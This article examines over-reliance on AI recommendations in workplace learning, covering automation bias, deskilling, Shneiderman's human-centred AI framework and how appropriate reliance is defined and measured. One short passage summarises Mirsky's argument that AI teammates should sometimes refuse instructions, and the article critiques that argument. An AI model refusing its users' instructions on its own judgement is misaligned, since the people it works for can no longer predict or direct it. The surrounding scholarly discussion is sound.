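# Over-reliance on AI recommendations in workplace learning, and the human-centred AI response

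## Workplace learning tools and what it means to rely on them

A workplace learning tool is any system through which people learn or practise job skills, including an assistant they use while doing real work. Many of these tools now use artificial intelligence (AI) to give recommendations, such as an answer to a customer's question, a score for a practice conversation, or a course to take next. People over-rely on such a tool when they follow its advice more than its accuracy and their own knowledge warrant. Their work may then be wrong, and they may also fail to get better at the job. One response is human-centred AI, a design approach that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman set out in 2020, which seeks both high automation and high human control.

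A British immigration case shows how the problem can arise. In June 2025 a law firm asked a tribunal to review the refusal of a graduate's application to stay in the country. Its twenty pages of legal argument cited four earlier decisions that the judge could not find under the references given, and one of the references was a garbled version of a ruling he had made himself. The firm first described the man who wrote the argument as a part-time trainee, and later as a "very junior caseworker". According to the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the firm at first blamed an outdated precedent, some blogs and personal notes. The supervising solicitor later accepted that AI had generated the false citations. Neither the junior nor the solicitor had checked them before the firm filed the papers.

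The judges treated this as mainly a failure of supervision and referred the solicitor to his regulator. In their view, a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who misses his own, because the supervisor also fails to help the junior develop. The solicitor had told them that his staff could not use AI at work. They answered that anyone with access to Google has access to AI. Much learning with AI probably happens without anybody having bought a learning product, when a junior person has a task and an AI answer appears on the screen.

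### What the tools recommend

Assistants and decision-support systems recommend answers or decisions to people as they work. A typical example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts documents, builds charts and summarises meetings inside ordinary office software. Callari and Puppione (2025), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Productivity Tools Support Workplace Learning?*, studied its use at a European manufacturer with about 40,000 employees. The company had given 802 of them licences, and 357 people answered the survey. From the written answers, the researchers concluded that Copilot can support both formal and informal learning. The answers show what employees think, but the survey did not test whether anyone had acquired a skill.

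General chatbots serve the same purpose for many people early in their careers. In *Does AI help young workers learn—or just work faster?*, LaSalle (2026) reports that two doctoral students at the Université de Montréal asked 26 young professionals to log their AI use for a week, then interviewed each of them. Some used AI as a tutor that was always available. One had joined an infrastructure project with little experience in the field and used AI to learn what she needed. Another asked it many beginner's questions to avoid pestering colleagues.

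Tutors, coaches and simulators work differently, because the learner makes an attempt and the system gives feedback on it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 participants practised empathic communication while an AI coach evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the dimensions measured, a large effect.

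A course or skill recommender chooses what a person should learn next. Adaptive learning platforms do this when they pick the next exercise based on a learner's earlier answers. Tay and Chen (2026), in *Empowering Learning in the Age of AI*, discuss such platforms, dashboards and AI mentors in a chapter on the insurer Prudential, OCBC Bank and Hilton in Singapore. They drew on public documents and wrote their cases as composite, fictionalised accounts, so the chapter is better evidence that companies use these tools than of how well they work. Sposato (2025), in *Beyond The Hype*, reviewed 180 papers on AI in workplace training and found it effective for personalising content and building routine skills, but less effective at helping people learn from one another.

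The best current figures on use come from the polling company Gallup and cover the United States. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 16% of employees used AI daily in their jobs in August 2026, 32% used it at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. A year earlier, the figures were 10%, 23% and 45% (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). Daily use in August 2026 was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and as low as 8% in other industries. Among employees who used AI in the second quarter of 2025, 36% said they used it to learn new things, and more than six in ten used chatbots or virtual assistants. These surveys cover AI use in general and don't measure how many people practise with an AI coach or choose their next course from a recommender's suggestions.

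### A trainee claims handler

In an invented example, a trainee is in her third month of handling claims at an insurance company. Each claim arrives with a file containing the policy, the customer's account, photographs and invoices. Software reads the file and suggests "pay", "refuse" or "investigate", and the trainee makes the decision. She can work through the file herself or click on the suggestion and move to the next claim. Her employer might also give her practice claims and score her handling of them, or let software pick the type of claim she practises next. But she sees the suggestions on live claims all day, and most of them are right.

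Trust is the trainee's attitude to the software, meaning how accurate she believes it is, and reliance is her behaviour, meaning whether she acts on what it shows. The two often go together, but a trainee who doubts the software may still click "pay" when forty files are waiting, and one who thinks highly of it may still read every invoice because her manager asks for reasons.

People's accounts of their own dependence are a weak guide to what they do. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of 13 interns and junior software developers, found that participants recognised dependence on AI as a problem among developers generally but denied it in their own case. Some may have been right about themselves, but it seems unlikely that all of them were if the general problem is real.

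Appropriate reliance on an AI tool means accepting its advice when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when it is wrong. A trainee who ignores a correct recommendation to investigate a claim because she dislikes being told what to do is under-relying, and the company may pay a fraudulent claim as a result. Appropriate reliance is hard to measure on live claims, because nobody may yet know which suggestions were right.

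### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated suggestions over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. The idea owes much to aviation. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM on what AI designers can learn from cockpits, recalls that accident analysts found pilots relying too heavily on early autopilots. Some pilots accepted the system's output blindly, while others failed to act because the system had not prompted them.

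Researchers call these errors of commission and errors of omission, and both can occur at the claims desk. Suppose a policy covers burst pipes but excludes slow leaks, and the software suggests "pay" on a claim for a ruined kitchen floor. The plumber's report in the file mentions staining that must have taken months to form. If the trainee pays, she commits an error of commission because she has followed a wrong suggestion despite the evidence in front of her. The false citations in the tribunal case were also an error of commission.

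Suppose a customer submits an invoice that another customer used in March, and the software does not suggest "investigate". The trainee has come to treat the absence of a warning as evidence that a claim is valid, so she does not check the invoice. This error of omission is probably the harder kind to catch, because the screen shows nothing for her to disagree with, and a manager who reviews only the claims marked "investigate" will never see it.

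### Why better work can leave a person no more skilled

If the trainee's decisions become faster and more accurate in the week the software arrives, her manager learns how well she performs with the software, but little about her own ability.

Psychologists separate performance from learning. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) describes performance as observable behaviour during a task, which outside supports can influence. Learning is an enduring change, shown when a person retains a skill and applies it to new problems independently. A student who crams the night before a test may perform well and remember little a month later. The researchers argue that studies of AI often fail to distinguish the two. They cite a meta-analysis of 69 studies on "student learning" that reported a large average gain in academic performance,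 about 0.7 of a standard deviation. They think much of that gain probably reflects immediate success at the task.

Fan puts the distinction into symbols. *Y* is the immediate output, such as the claims the trainee decides this week. *K*₀ and *K*₁ are what she can do without the tool before and after a period of using it, so her learning is Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀. A correct suggestion raises *Y* as soon as she accepts it, but it raises Δ*K* only if she does some of the thinking herself. Her assisted performance can therefore rise while her unassisted performance stays flat or falls.

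Research on "desirable difficulties" gives a reason to expect this. Practice that feels harder, such as recalling a rule from memory or finding one's own mistakes, often produces more durable learning than practice that goes smoothly. A trainee who must decide whether a leak was sudden has to recall the exclusion and test it against the photographs. If the tool has already recommended "pay", she can skip both steps.

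Added difficulty helps only if the task is achievable, as Tay and Chen note, and the learner gets timely feedback. Fan cites a semester-long trial of 329 students in which those given direct feedback had roughly three times the odds of revising their work, compared with those given only prompts to reflect. Fan considers the wider explanation, that results depend on who does the cognitive work, a strong candidate but not yet established. Experimenters have randomly assigned the interfaces people use, but not how people think while using them.

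*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) covers two workplace studies that point in different directions. In a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers, AI improved junior lawyers' drafting more than senior lawyers'. On a later task without AI, the seniors had most of the advantage, and the juniors showed no average gain.

The other study followed 5,172 customer-support agents. An AI assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by 30% among the least skilled and experienced. The agents kept part of their gains during system outages. One possible reason is that the assistant had learned from the conversations of successful agents and, as *Verified, not generated* (2026) puts it, passed their practices on to novices. A support agent who reads a good reply fifty times may well remember it, but it is less clear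 that reading good patent drafts teaches anyone to draft a patent.

Poor performance without a tool can have two quite different causes. One is deskilling, the loss of a skill that a person already had. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied an IT service firm whose managers withdrew the software that had automated its accounting for fixed assets. According to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the accountants had used an automated system for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks without it. The software was not AI, but people now fear that AI will cause the same kind of loss. In a later article, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), the same team added that neither workers nor managers may notice the erosion.

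Failure to acquire skill, which some researchers call never-skilling, happens earlier, when the AI does the work that would have taught the person. Several of the young professionals in Montreal worried about this, and some chose to do a task by hand because they thought they would not develop the skill otherwise. The distinction affects how the damage can be detected. Testing the accountants before and after would have shown a decline. The same test on the claims trainee might show no change, since she had no skill to lose. Only a comparison with trainees who learned without the software would show what she had missed.

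### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Most of this problem is older than AI assistants. In *Ironies of Automation*, which discusses industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that a designer who considers human operators unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

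Automation makes people worse at both monitoring a process and taking over when needed. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a process may handle it like a beginner. People learn how an industrial plant behaves only by operating it and getting feedback, and classroom teaching without practice is no substitute. Yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. When monitoring, even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

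Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control. Two years later, the crew of a China Airlines 747 relied on the autopilot during an engine failure and became disoriented, and the plane fell 30,000 feet.

Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which nobody could expect later operators to have. She wrote that a person who follows a computer's advice "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'". She suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She thought that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to step in, might need the greatest investment in training.

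Parts of this apply poorly to office work, because a plant operator may have seconds to act, while a claims handler can usually take an afternoon and ask a colleague. The argument about practice still applies well. If the insurer's software becomes able to settle claims for burst pipes and cracked windscreens without a person, the trainee will receive only the disputed, strange or possibly fraudulent claims. She will have handled very few of the ordinary ones from which earlier trainees learned what a normal claim looks like.

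## Shneiderman's case for high automation with high human control

Bainbridge described what happens when designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest. Nearly four decades later, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) cited her among the critics of machine autonomy and argued that designers need not divide the work that way. Designers had assumed that more automation must mean less human control. He thought this was false and had led to dangerous products. His paper is about cars, aircraft, cameras and medical devices, as is much of his later book, *Human-Centered AI* (2022). The paper does not discuss workplace learning tools, so applying its argument to them is an inference.

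### The argument

In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank published a list of ten levels of automation that engineers still cite. At level 1 the computer offers no help and the person makes every decision. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The insurer's claims software is at level 4, or at level 5 if the trainee's click also sends the money.

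Shneiderman's first premise is that this list treats more automation as less human control, because each step up transfers some control from the person to the computer. He calls the list "mind-limiting" and admits that his own textbooks repeated the idea. Later researchers split automation into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), but he thought these stages still implied that full automation was the goal. The Society of Automotive Engineers built the same trade-off into its six levels for self-driving cars. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. People still take them seriously. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a survey study, describes human control as a spectrum from full human control to full AI autonomy.

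The second premise is that automation and control can vary separately. Suppose one version of the claims software shows the trainee only the word "pay" and a button. Another shows the policy clause and the plumber's report behind the suggestion, and lets her correct a wrong date and see whether the suggestion changes. Both versions are at level 4, but she has far more control over the second. One of Shneiderman's own examples is the phone camera, which sets the aperture, finds the focus and compensates for a shaking hand, while the user frames the picture and chooses the moment. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can correct it by touching the person's face on the screen. In an interview with the technology site TechTalks, republished by The Next Web as *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022), Shneiderman called the belief that control and automation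 compete "the misguided idea that it is a zero-sum game".

Third, he holds that the best designs for complex and poorly understood tasks, where the context keeps changing, combine high automation with high human control. Fourth, he holds that such designs are more likely to be reliable, safe and trustworthy, and will dramatically improve human performance. These premises rest on his belief that people and computers are different kinds of thing, so a good design uses the distinctive abilities of each.

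The cameras establish the second premise, since a single clear case shows that high automation and high control can coexist. The evidence for the third and fourth premises is weaker, consisting of mature products that people like and accidents in which people had too little control. The paper has no experiment that compares a design high in both automation and control with an alternative for the same task, so these two premises are best read as a plausible design hypothesis.

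### Four quadrants and two danger zones

Shneiderman plots automation on the horizontal axis and human control on the vertical, giving four quadrants. Simple devices such as clocks and mousetraps are low on both, as are land mines. Airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers combine high automation with low control because they must act before a person could. Riding a bicycle, playing the piano and baking combine high control with low automation, and people do them partly for the pleasure of improving. The usual goal is high automation with high control, though he says this is not always right. As a task becomes standardised, designers can safely hand more of it to the computer.

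Shneiderman also marks two danger zones at the edges of the chart, and gives his fullest example for excessive automation. The Boeing 737 MAX had software, MCAS, that relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed the software could not fail, and they left it out of the pilots' manual. Nobody trained the pilots to switch it off, and two crashes killed 346 people.

Shneiderman warns against excessive human control as well as excessive automation, because a machine that gives people too much control can let them make deadly mistakes. His remedy is the interlock, a device that blocks an action under set conditions. One kind stops a drunk driver from starting a car, and another keeps an oven door shut above 600°F. A third lets pilots engage reverse thrust only after a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. High human control, in his sense, therefore still allows a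 machine to block some of the user's actions.

His most detailed example is pain relief for patients after surgery or with severe cancer. A drip bag that delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular intervals has low automation and low human control. With more automation but little control, a machine chooses the doses and varies them by time of day, activity and readings from body sensors, although no sensor measures how much pain the patient feels. With more control and little automation, the patient squeezes a trigger to get a dose. An interlock then blocks another dose, typically for six to ten minutes, and caps the total over one to four hours.

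In the version with high automation and high human control, the patient still squeezes the pump's trigger, but software uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose for that patient and disease, and prevents an overdose. The patient can ask why the limits matter and how the device works. Staff in a hospital control centre watch hundreds of pumps, deal with power failures, review the records and collect data to improve the next model.

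### The claims trainee's tool in four versions

Shneiderman did not apply this exercise to a training tool, so the four versions below are invented, based on the claims example. *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (2023), a systematic review, similarly adapted his quadrants to software that teaches students or analyses data about their learning.

| | Low automation | High automation |
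|---|---|---|
| **High control** | The trainee works through each practice claim herself, with a searchable copy of the policy and a supervisor to ask. She picks the claims. On live work, the system blocks any payment above a set limit. | Software reads the file, links each point to the evidence and the policy clause, and revises its suggestion when she corrects a fact. She chooses how much help to see and makes the decision. The payment limit still applies, and a senior handler watches results across all trainees. |
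| **Low control** | Every trainee reads the same twenty worked claims in the same order and answers the same questions. | Software picks her practice claims, decides each live claim and shows her the result. She cannot see its reasons or change either choice. |

One product could fall into several of these cells. The same review notes that an educational system may offer features with different mixtures of control and automation for different tasks and users. For example, an insurer might buy software that gives trainees a great deal of control over live claims but none over what they practise.

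By Shneiderman's reasoning, the top right version is probably best for live claims, because the work is complex and the facts vary. It is less clearly best for a trainee in her third month. If she can choose how much help to see, and forty files are waiting, she may well choose all of it every time, which would leave her with high control but doing little of the thinking. The top left version is slower and produces more mistakes, but she might learn more from it.

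### Interface principles and the three supports

To give people control over a highly automated machine, Shneiderman offers six rules for its interface. He calls them the Prometheus Principles, after the Greek god who gave people fire:

- consistent interfaces, so that users can form, express and revise what they intend
- a continuous visual display of the objects and actions that matter
- actions that are rapid, incremental and reversible
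- informative feedback that acknowledges each action
- progress indicators that show the current status
- completion reports that confirm the job is done

A lift follows most of these rules. The button lights when a passenger presses it, a display shows the current floor, and a tone sounds on arrival. If the claims desk followed them, the file would stay on screen beside the suggestion, and each payment would wait a few hours before going out so that the trainee could cancel it.

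The feedback from a lit lift button shows only that the request has been registered. A learner needs to know whether her decision was right, and on a live claim that information may come months later or never. A trainee could therefore repeat the same error every day while using a tool that follows all six rules.

Shneiderman thought systems needed more than a good interface, so he paired each of his three goals, which include reliability and safety, with practices outside it. Reliability comes from technical work by engineers, who keep audit trails that record in detail what a system did, as an aircraft's flight recorder does. They also run benchmark tests and keep checking the data for errors and bias. Safety comes from management, through leaders who commit to it, staff who can report problems, and internal boards that review failures and near misses.

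Shneiderman argues that trust comes from independent oversight by regulators, professional bodies, certifying organisations, auditors and insurers, who can all examine a product from outside the company that made it. He prefers the word "trustworthy" to "trusted", since people may trust a system that does not deserve it. In *Human-Centered AI, by Ben Shneiderman*, a review in a business ethics journal, Killoran and Park (2024) write that his book has four levels of governance because it separates government regulation from other outside oversight.

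If the trainee pays the claim for the slow leak, an audit trail would show how long she had the plumber's report open, and a near-miss review might find that five other trainees had paid similar claims. Neither would help much if her manager used the records only to count the files she closed. That problem is more a matter for organisational audits than for design.

### Mastery, deskilling and vigilance

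Shneiderman's 2020 paper describes a quadrant where people want mastery. He writes that they may choose to use computers there "for training, review, or guidance", but that many want to act independently because doing so builds competence and confidence in their own ability.

Shneiderman's examples are mostly leisure activities that people do for their own sake, whereas few people handle burst-pipe claims for that reason. But an employer has a practical reason to want the same independence, because somebody must be able to tell when the software is wrong. The passage therefore supports giving a trainee some work in the top left quadrant even when her eventual job will be in the top right, although he does not draw this conclusion himself.

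In the other passage, near the end, Shneiderman admits that "difficult questions" remain. They include the loss of skills that people may need when automation fails, and how people can stay vigilant when they have less to do. These are Bainbridge's two problems, and Shneiderman leaves them open.

Shneiderman had sounded more confident in the 1990s, when he debated Pattie Maes, a computer scientist who favoured software agents that act on a user's behalf. He preferred direct manipulation, in which users act on objects they can see, for instance by filtering a display with sliders. According to course notes from Harvard's Glassman Lab, he argued that direct manipulation does not deskill users. That may be true of a slider that filters houses by price, because the user still compares the houses. But when software has already analysed the evidence and produced a recommendation, users can manipulate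 the display freely without assessing the evidence themselves.

He returned to vigilance in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (Shneiderman, 2022), an article for the US National Academy of Engineering. He wrote that fatigue, distraction and complacency can reduce vigilance, and that AI could help by engaging people, alerting them and giving them immediate feedback on their performance. An alert may refocus an expert who has stopped paying attention, but a novice who never learned what to look for needs something else. The article's central aim is to raise performance, and it does not separately address what people can do once the tool is gone.

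### Whether the two axes are independent

In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of sixty years of ideas about people working with computers, Tong (2026) calls the two axes independent. That is hard to accept for a single decision at a single moment, because the trainee does not decide the amount of a payment if the software does. The camera seems to avoid this trade-off because the user and the software control different things.

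The best reply is in Shneiderman's 2022 article, which divides control more finely. A person and a machine can control different parts of a job, or control it over different timescales. In aviation, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the plane minute by minute, ground staff change flight plans by the hour, and airline managers decide on maintenance week by week. The right division also varies by task. Shneiderman would let a car do most of the parking but leave the driver in full control near an emergency vehicle, because a police officer may be giving hand signals. The division can also change over the years, as it did when automatic gearboxes became good enough for most drivers to prefer them.

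This answers the objection for a system as a whole. But "high control" here means control over the parts of a task that matter to the person, and someone has to decide which parts those are. Within each part, more automation often still means less control. A photographer who leaves the aperture to the phone gets a sharper picture but learns nothing about apertures, which may not matter to her. If the claims software always finds the relevant policy clause and leaves the final decision to the trainee, she will practise deciding but get little practice at finding the clause, which might be half the skill.

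Pacailler, Yahoodik and colleagues (2022) raise limited attention as another reason for doubt in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a critique with the same main title as the paper it discusses. They point out that watching an automated system uses attention that people also need for their main task. Pilots and controllers have long training and strong reasons to avoid accidents, while ordinary users may have neither the knowledge nor the wish to take control. In one survey they cite, 83% of drivers could not predict how adaptive cruise control would behave in a particular situation.

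Adding automation may reduce how much control people actually exercise, even if the designer keeps all the manual controls. Pacailler and colleagues would keep the framework but add the user's experience, workload and surroundings to it, and let people keep adjusting how much they automate. Shneiderman would probably accept most of that, since he too wants people to choose how much automated help they get.

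Financial incentives can also link high automation to low human control. Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, drew on an analysis of 24,758 AI patents filed over a decade and found that most favoured replacing human work over assisting it. They found little sign of human-centred AI in the patents, which they attribute partly to incentives to cut labour costs. Few companies may choose to build systems with both high automation and high human control, even if such systems are possible. For example, an insurer that buys software to halve the time spent on each claim seems unlikely to let trainees use the saved time to examine the evidence.

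### What an override button gives a novice

Shneiderman wants people to be able to override a machine, as firefighters can with a lift. A firefighter knows why the lift should ignore other passengers, but the claims trainee may have no idea whether the AI's suggestion is wrong.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four things a person needs to oversee a system effectively. She needs causal power, meaning that her actions can change the outcome. She needs epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it. She needs enough self-control to decide on an action and carry it through, which a dull or exhausting job can take away. And she must want to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", as when a stop button does not work or nobody in the workplace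 acts on what the overseer does.

In the kitchen-floor claim, the trainee has causal power because her "refuse" button works. But if she does not know that staining points to a slow leak, she has no reason to press it. She may also lack self-control on a busy afternoon. On this account, the button alone does not make her an effective overseer, though experiments are needed to show whether real trainees catch bad advice.

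Having a choice only in name may also affect how people see their part in an outcome. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. Employees in this position may therefore not see themselves as a safeguard, even when their employer relies on them as one.

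Shneiderman asks for systems that people can understand and predict as well as control. He complained that the 737 MAX pilots lacked the knowledge they needed, because nobody had told them about the software or trained them to override it. According to the article in The Next Web, those who want less human control object that people make many mistakes and that few will bother to learn the controls. Shneiderman answers that better interfaces can deal with both problems.

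Liu and Xu (2025) defend a similar position in *Human-controllable AI*. They say meaningful control combines understanding, effective intervention, and responsibility that others can trace to a person. If a doctor disputes an AI diagnosis, for example, the system must let her change it and must then act on the change.

These replies work well for a pilot or a doctor, who already knows enough to use a good explanation, but less well for a learner. The software can show the trainee that it relied on the plumber's report, but to judge whether it read the report correctly, she needs the knowledge she is there to learn.

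The pain pump suggests a partial solution. The patient knows no pharmacology but still has real control, because she only has to judge how much it hurts, which she knows best, and the machine handles the dose. A designer could similarly start by giving a trainee decisions she can already judge, such as whether the customer's account matches the photographs, and add more as she learns. The designer would have to keep changing the division of work, whereas the patient's part in using the pump stays much the same.

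### Whether anyone can measure control

In 2020 Shneiderman called for objective, task-specific measures of control and autonomy. The lack of such measures matters more than he suggests. To test whether designs high in both are safer, researchers must first classify the designs without looking at their outcomes. Otherwise they could too easily count successful products as high in control and failed ones as low.

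Even familiar products are hard to place on the two axes. Tong puts a word processor with a spell-checker low on both, whereas Shneiderman mentions spell-checking as a feature that designers have built carefully to preserve user control. He also counts the lift among his examples of high control with high automation, although passengers choose only the floor. This could be justified if the floor is all they want to choose, but the vertical axis would then measure how well people's control matches their wishes rather than how much control they have.

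One possible way to measure human control is to ask people how much control they feel. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) used this alongside measures of behaviour in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. They had 24 people overtake slower traffic on a two-lane road in a driving simulator. The car stayed at 50 km/h and the drivers controlled only the steering, with help from an automated system. In every automated trial, the system failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, so the driver had to step in. Afterwards, the drivers rated statements from 1 to 10, including one that they had sufficient control.

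George and colleagues expected drivers who reacted faster to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with higher ratings of control. Some drivers may have felt so comfortable that they waited longer, though the study can't confirm this. The study was small, its participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university community, and the researchers treat the results as preliminary. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on a questionnaire that asks trainees whether they feel in charge.

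The book proposes a scale for assessing how trustworthy a system is, which is a related but different quantity. Killoran and Park doubt the scale would be useful in practice because it includes subjective items such as "fairness was tested". They worry that companies could use it to justify a system they had barely examined, and would prefer incentives to test AI before release.

The quadrants can be useful without numbers. Shneiderman used them to sketch four pain pumps where a designer might otherwise have sketched one, and designers of training tools can do the same. But this use does not support the claim that one quadrant is more likely than the others to produce safe systems.

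### Tools or teammates

Shneiderman also wrote in 2020 that computers "are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". Tong traces the dispute over this view to two visions from the early 1960s. J.C.R. Licklider hoped that people would think with a computer as they do with a colleague whose abilities complement their own. Douglas Engelbart described computers as part of a system for increasing what a person can do. Shneiderman sides with Engelbart. In *Human-Centered AI* (2021), a magazine article recalling the debate with Maes, Shneiderman wrote that starting from machine autonomy is dangerous, and blamed that approach for stock market flash crashes and fatal accidents with self-driving cars.

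Shneiderman makes his fullest case in *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his 2022 book. Computers bear no legal or moral responsibility, so calling one a teammate blurs who must answer for a mistake. Computers also have abilities that people lack, and a designer who imitates people may waste those abilities. He describes a team that built a rescue robot to send its operators text messages about what it was "seeing", when a photograph would have told them more and sooner. He also considers people the creative force in discovery and art. He prefers terms such as "supertool" and "tele-bot", a device that a person controls, often from a distance.

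Shneiderman seems right that people, not software, are responsible, at least as the law stands. When the junior caseworker's false citations reached the Upper Tribunal, the judges referred the supervising solicitor to his regulator. Some learners see responsibility the same way. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) reports a study in which students helped to design an AI mediator for their project teams. One participant argued that an AI should not count as a team member because it cannot take responsibility for what it says. Another expected that teammates in a deadlock would dismiss the AI's judgement, saying it did not understand the situation.

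Shneiderman's opponents mostly accept that people must remain responsible. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, works within the human-centred approach and describes modern AI as both a tool and a possible collaborator, since it can adapt and take the initiative in ways that older software could not. He considers worries about losing control valid and insists that people keep leadership and final authority, so much of his disagreement with Shneiderman is about terminology.

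Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI teammates should sometimes refuse instructions, because strict obedience can be unsafe. Shneiderman's interlocks, such as those in aircraft landing gear, already block unsafe instructions without being considered teammates. But the designer of an interlock decides in advance when it will block an instruction, so a pilot can learn the conditions, while Mirsky wants AI to have more autonomy in that decision. A trainee would find it harder to learn when such a system was likely to refuse her instructions.

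Shneiderman's case is weaker on the separate question of whether people work or learn better when they treat AI as a teammate. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical maintenance system that joins the technicians' meeting, justifies its warning and discusses what to do about it. The technicians would then oversee the AI by arguing with it. An apprentice might learn a good deal from hearing experienced technicians do so, though nobody has tested this.

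*To Use or to Refuse?* (2025), a study of engineering design students, describes a team that treated AI as a critical teammate. The team gave the same design prompt to four chatbots and reviewed the answers together. This is good practice, and the opposite of the blind acceptance one might fear from the teammate metaphor. However, the comparison was the useful step, and students could do it equally well while thinking of the chatbots as tools.

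Shneiderman concedes that users "should feel fine" about calling their computers teammates, and directs his objection at designers. He also allows that human-like machines have succeeded as entertainment, crash test dummies and medical mannequins. The mannequins are an important exception for workplace learning because medical staff practise on them. A chatbot that plays an angry customer disputing a refused insurance claim serves a similar purpose, and must behave like a person to be useful. His objection applies to software designed to seem like a colleague while the trainee decides real claims, but not to a simulated customer.

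## What counts as over-reliance and how it is measured

A trainee can have every control that Shneiderman recommends and still accept each suggestion without opening the file. She is over-relying on the software if she follows its suggestions more than its accuracy and her own knowledge warrant. That is hard to measure, so most experimenters use a simpler definition. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, a study of AI-supported fact-checking, define over-reliance in the typical way, as accepting AI output when it is incorrect or delegating a decision to AI when that is inappropriate.

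Under both definitions, an experienced handler over-relies on the software by paying a claim because the software suggested it, despite having recognised a slow leak from the plumber's report. The definitions can conflict when a system is usually right and the person has no way to tell when it is wrong.

### Judging the result or the decision

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue against what they call outcome-graded reliance, which counts accepting advice as appropriate only if the advice was correct. In their example, a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure about a case and follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, but the AI turns out to be wrong. By the outcome-graded standard she over-relied, although following the AI clearly gave her the better chance of being right.

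They give two more cases. A patient who sees the best doctor in the world may still have a bad result, but seeing that doctor was not a mistake. In the second case, two loan applications are identical in every recorded detail, so an AI gives both the same recommendation, and the loan officer follows it each time. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, judging by outcome means the officer relied on the AI appropriately once and inappropriately once, despite having no way to tell the applications apart.

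Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should accept advice when the AI is more likely than she is to be right, and reject it otherwise. On this view, following a usually accurate system on a case it gets wrong is not over-reliance, unless the person knew, or could easily have found out, something that made the advice doubtful. In the kitchen-floor claim, the software's average accuracy is no longer the best guide once the trainee has read about the staining.

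The kind of error also affects when a person should rely on AI. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes random errors, which have no detectable pattern, from systematic ones. If all the errors are random, it is best always to follow either the person or the software, whichever is more accurate on average. But if the software regularly misses slow leaks, a person can learn to distrust it on those claims, and the two together can do better than either would alone.

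It is difficult to decide what a person could have known. A trainee who has never learned that staining points to a slow leak may be acting reasonably when she pays, while a senior handler who does the same is over-relying. But a trainee can look things up or ask someone, so it seems fair to count what she could have found out with reasonable effort. By this standard, accepting the false citations in the immigration case was over-reliance even if most of the chatbot's citations were genuine, because checking a reference takes minutes and the client's right to stay in the country was at stake.

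One objection to the strategy standard is that it is too lenient on people who accept everything. Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that someone who accepts all the advice of a highly accurate system may perform well but is merely complying. Fok and Weld have the better argument for a single decision, since a person who cannot improve on the advice has no reason to reject it. The objection is stronger for a trainee, who is supposed to learn to improve on the advice.

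Experimenters mostly judge reliance by outcome, because they know the right answers but rarely know what each participant could have worked out. Outcomes are more informative over many cases than in one. A trainee who accepts wrong suggestions as readily as right ones is not telling them apart, whatever the reason.

### Dependence that does little harm

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) treats over-reliance as a failure of judgement in a particular instance. Overdependence is a longer pattern in which people substitute a system for their own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. A lawyer who uses a chatbot once and files a false citation has over-relied on it without being dependent. An accountant who can no longer do long division depends on a calculator but may never have accepted a wrong answer from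 one.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that few people worry about calculators because they are highly reliable, the lost skill is narrow, and errors usually do little harm. One can add that a calculator is nearly always at hand, whereas managers at the IT service firm withdrew the accountants' software.

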